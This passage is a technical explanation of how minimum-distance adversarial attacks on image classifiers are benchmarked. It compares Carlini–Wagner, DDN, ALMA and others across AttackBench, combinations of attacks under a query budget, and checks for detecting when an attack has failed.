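| Network | Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps | ALMA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
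| Ordinary | 99.98%, 1.35 | 99.77%, 1.35 | 100%, 1.37 | 100%, 1.32 |
| Adversarially trained for L2 | 99.96%, 2.76 | 99.59%, 2.69 | 100%, 2.66 | 100%, 2.59 |
| TRADES | 99.99%, 3.32 | 99.97%, 2.28 | 100%, 1.91 | 100%, 1.55 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.61%, none | 2.63%, none | 99.27%, 0.97 | 100%, 1.26 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded almost every time on three networks but almost never on the fourth. Rony and colleagues summarise the four success rates with a geometric mean (the fourth root of their product), which a single low value pulls down sharply. The ordinary average would have been 75.6%.

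The paper doesn't explain the failure on CROWN-IBP, but the results rule out some causes. The network isn't especially robust in L2, since DDN found an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 0.97 for half of the images. More steps made almost no difference. The surrogate and the search over c probably didn't cause the failure on their own, because EAD uses both and succeeded on 91% of images on the same network, though for the L1 distance. EAD uses neither the change of variables nor Adam, so those two are the most likely causes. But both worked well on the other three networks, and the benchmark has no experiment that tests them separately.

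On the TRADES network, the step budget had a large effect that the averages don't show. Running the Carlini–Wagner attack for ten times as many steps left its success rate unchanged but cut its median distance from 3.32 to 2.28. Even the longer run made the network look almost 50% more robust than ALMA did.

On CIFAR-10, every L2 attack in the benchmark succeeded on at least 99.8% of images, and the distances were similar. The median distance, again as a geometric mean over networks, was 0.40 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.38 for ALMA. ALMA reached 0.40 in only 100 iterations, with about an eightieth of the passes used by the shorter Carlini–Wagner search. The gap was wider on ImageNet, at 0.57 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.35 for ALMA, and the longer Carlini–Wagner search again brought no improvement.

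ALMA's main advantage was reliability. With 1,000 iterations, it found an adversarial example for every image in the L1 and L2 tests, but not always the closest one. On CROWN-IBP, DDN's median distance was 23% smaller than ALMA's. For L1 on ImageNet, FMN's median was 7.58 and ALMA's was 12.10, although FMN failed on 6% of the images. In both cases, as in the five-image example, the attack with the smaller median failed on some images.

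Another weakness of the benchmark is that ALMA's developers ran it themselves, with an initial step size chosen for each distance. They left out the Brendel–Bethge attack because its official code kept crashing.

### AttackBench and the optimality index

AttackBench tried to compare attacks under equal conditions. It covers five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, both defended and undefended, and allows each attack a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the model counts the passes, so the attack's code needs no changes. Once the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and zero gradients. It also stores the closest adversarial example that the attack has visited, in case the attack returns a worse one.

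Cinà and colleagues point out that neither the success rate nor the median shows how far an attack is from the best possible result. Since the true minimum distances are unknown, they use the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. These distances give a reference curve. The optimality index compares the areas under the two curves:

index = (ρ₀ε₀ − area of the attack) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area of the reference).

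Here ρ₀ is the accuracy without perturbations, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. The areas cover budgets from zero to ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero.

In the five-image example, the reference distances are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.2, so ε₀ is 2.2. The area under a curve is the average distance, with each failure counted as 2.2. The areas are 1.00 for A, 1.22 for B and 0.98 for the reference. A scores (2.2 − 1.00)/(2.2 − 0.98), or 98%, and B scores (2.2 − 1.22)/(2.2 − 0.98), or 80%. A is well ahead of B on this index, but not on the mean over successes.

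Because the hardest image determines ε₀, a method can score highly even when its distances are noticeably larger than another's. A's perturbation on the third image is 14% larger than B's, which lowers A's score by 1.6 percentage points. If the fifth image had required a distance of 22 instead of 2.2, the same excess would have lowered it by only 0.1 points.

The table shows average scores over the CIFAR-10 models for three groups of attacks. σ-zero is a gradient-based attack designed for the L0 distance.

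| Distance | Highest score | Best with an adaptive multiplier | With a search over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PDPGD, 39.3% | none tested |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | PDPGD, 93.2% | EAD, 70% |
| L2 | DDN and auto-PGD, 92.9% | PDGD, 91.7% | not in the top five |
| L∞ | targeted auto-PGD, 97.6% | PDPGD, 90.8% | Carlini–Wagner, 62.5% |

Attacks with an adaptive multiplier did well for every distance except L0, and one of them came first for L1. ALMA did not reach the top five on CIFAR-10, but it came fourth for L1 on ImageNet with 92.5%. EAD, which searches for a fixed weight, scored 90.7% in the same ImageNet comparison, so this approach can also produce good results within 2,000 passes.

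Cinà and colleagues shortened the Carlini–Wagner search to fit the budget. With nine values of c, this would leave about 111 steps for each instead of the usual 10,000. The low L∞ score therefore shows that the attack is inefficient, but it is little evidence of how close its adversarial examples would be to the original inputs after a full run.

An attack's success rate doesn't measure how much it changes the image. On one adversarially trained network, PDPGD's L0 attack succeeded on every image but scored 14.5% because it changed far more pixels than necessary. σ-zero scored 99.2% on the same network.

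Nearly all the top attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its size doesn't determine the step length, and the top-ranked ones shrink their steps during the run. This is consistent with the problems that logit scale causes elsewhere. But the benchmark compares whole attacks, so it can't show how much either feature contributes.

### What the choice of library changes

For L1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, scored about 26%. The main difference is that ART by default starts the attack from five random points instead of one. The restarts use up the passes at the first few values of ε, so the attack stops before trying smaller ones. Without a limit on passes, the restarts would probably have helped.

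On ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2% for L2 and 39.1% for L∞, while the version in AdvLib, a library that Rony helped to write, scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used cross-entropy as its loss, and AdvLib used the difference-of-logits ratio. If the loss accounts for the whole gap, changing it raised the score by almost 60 points, which is more than the difference between the best and fifth-best attacks for either distance.

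Some versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack and FAB also waste backward passes. They compute the gradients of two logits separately and subtract one from the other, although subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient in one backward pass. If each step uses one forward pass, an attack limited to 2,000 passes in total can take 1,000 steps with one backward pass per step, but only 666 with two.

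Cinà and colleagues also found that the original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if any image in a batch is still correctly classified after initialisation. The Foolbox version runs, but it succeeded on only about 38% of images for L1 and L2 and was among the lowest-scoring attacks for both. The attack begins with a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary inward, so it should have an adversarial example from the start. The low success rate suggests a problem with the initialisation or the code rather than with the idea.

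### Dividing a budget among attacks

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so each missed closer adversarial examples that others found. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues study how to divide a limited number of passes among several attacks. They use 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. Their pool contains seven attacks (PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, APGD-min, ALMA, DDN and σ-zero) but not the Carlini–Wagner attack.

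Each solver can also run from random starting points, if it supports them, or aim at any of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run can make at most 1,000 passes, called "queries". The reference for each image is the closest adversarial example that the whole pool finds when every run uses all its queries.

A greedy algorithm builds the combination from 17 of the models:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
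2. For every possible increase in one run's allowance, compute how much the average optimality index would rise per added query.
3. Make the increase with the largest gain per query.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or nothing improves the index.

The table shows how the algorithm divided 12,000 queries, including restarts and targeted runs. A dash means the pool has no version of the attack for that distance.

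| Distance | σ-zero | APGD-min | PDGD and PDPGD | ALMA | FMN | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 8,500 | – | 3,200 | – | 300 | – |
| L1 | – | 9,000 | 2,700 | 0 | 300 | – |
| L2 | – | 2,900 | 6,100 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| L∞ | – | 7,500 | 3,500 | – | 1,000 | – |

For L2, the two attacks with adaptive multipliers, PDGD and ALMA, receive 9,100 of the 12,000 queries. Most of PDGD's share goes to restarts and targeted runs, and only 1,000 queries go to its first run. ALMA has no random restarts in this pool, so its remaining 2,000 queries go to targeted runs. Scionis and colleagues replaced PDPGD's L0 proximal operator with one that produces sparser perturbations, which may explain its large share for L0 despite its poor result in AttackBench.

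DDN receives nothing, although it was joint first for L2 on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench. This can happen because the algorithm selects attacks by how much they add to the others. Suppose attack P finds distances of 1, 1, 1 and 1.9 on four images, Q finds 1, 1, 1 and 2, and R finds 2, 2, 2 and 1. P is the best single attack and R is by far the worst. But adding Q to P changes nothing, while adding R lowers the fourth distance to 1. An algorithm limited to two attacks will therefore choose P and R.

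DDN's allocation of zero queries therefore suggests that the chosen attacks already find most of what DDN would contribute. The allocation doesn't show that DDN is weak, or that PDGD, which received 6,100 queries, is the strongest L2 attack. The greedy algorithm may also miss the best combination, because it never takes back queries it has assigned.

### How the combination compares with AutoAttack

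Scionis and colleagues tested their combinations on the 13 models they hadn't used to build them. The average index was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the other 17, so the allocation doesn't seem to depend on the particular models.

They also compared the combinations with AutoAttack, which they ran at ten budgets, joining the results with straight lines to estimate its whole curve. With 12,000 queries, the combination matched or exceeded AutoAttack's index on all 13 models for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞.

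At the single budget for which researchers normally use it, AutoAttack was stronger than the L∞ combination on 8 of the 13 models. The L2 combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 and lowered the share of images still classified correctly by a further 1.5 percentage points on average. The largest L2 difference was on an ImageNet model at ε = 3, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the combination left 15.5%. AutoAttack often uses fewer queries for a single-budget test, between 372 and 7,006 for L2 on these models.

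The index measures distance from the best result in the pool, not from the true minimum. If every solver misses the same nearby adversarial example, the reference doesn't include it and all the scores remain high. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. The pool also doesn't include the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the study doesn't show whether a long run of it would improve on the reference.

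This matters when someone uses the curves to choose between defences. Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence with 4,000 queries first. If its curve is below the 12,000-query curve of an established defence, they would reject it without running more, because further queries can only lower the new curve. But the established defence's curve is also an upper bound on its robustness, so a stronger attack could lower it too.

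### Failures that no multiplier repairs

No weight on the surrogate helps when its gradient is exactly zero, as happens when probabilities round to zero. The only remedies are to change the surrogate, start from a different point or use an attack that needs no gradients. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), note that many defences seemed robust only because they made gradient-based attacks fail.

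The simplest test of an attack is its success rate without a distance limit, which should be 100%. The 2.61% on CROWN-IBP therefore shows that the attack failed, even if the true minimum distances are unknown. Passing this test doesn't prove that an attack is good, since PDPGD passed it for L0 on the network where it scored 14.5%.

Attacks with adaptive multipliers also need enough iterations. On CROWN-IBP, ALMA succeeded on almost 99% of images after only 100 iterations, but its median L2 distance was 4.96, compared with 1.26 after 1,000 iterations. The success rate alone would not reveal this roughly fourfold error in the distance.

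A plot of the best distance so far against the number of passes shows whether an attack has run long enough. If the curve is still falling at the end, the attack needs more passes. Scionis and colleagues recorded the distance every ten queries, and for some runs the greedy algorithm allotted only 100 or 200 queries because more would rarely have helped.

Rerunning an attack from the start with more iterations is a less direct test. For L1 on ImageNet, FMN's success rate fell from 94.33% with 100 iterations to 93.93% with 1,000. Attacks like FMN stretch their step-size schedule over the whole run, so a run of 1,000 iterations doesn't begin with the same steps as a run of 100. Such a drop means that the longer run missed some adversarial examples that the shorter one found. Keeping the closer result from either run avoids this loss.

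Adding a constraint can also reveal that an attack missed adversarial examples. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) fix an L1 budget and add a limit on how much any single coordinate may change. Every perturbation that meets both limits also meets the L1 budget alone, so the extra limit can't make a perfect attack more successful. Yet limiting each coordinate to 4/255 raised auto-PGD's success rate on an ImageNet vision transformer from 63.50% to 67.25%. The attack without the limit must therefore have missed an adversarial example on at least 3.75% of the images. The two versions also use different projection code, so the comparison doesn't establish exactly why the original attack missed them.

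Shirian and colleagues also show that an attack's success can depend heavily on when it enforces a constraint. Projecting onto both limits at every step gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than running the attack without the coordinate limit and clipping the result afterwards. Clipping at the end removes part of the perturbation without compensating for the loss elsewhere. A model tested with clipping at the end could therefore look almost immune to attacks that work very well within the same limits.

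Faulty code is harder to detect, because it can produce plausible distances. Running a second implementation helps, as the ART and AdvLib results show, if both use the same loss, number of restarts and budget. So does attacking a linear classifier, because the minimum distance can be calculated from a formula. On the two-pixel classifier, a correct L2 attack should return a distance just above 0.4. If it returns 0.6, it has a bug or a bad setting, and if it returns 0.3, it has reported an image that the classifier still gets right.
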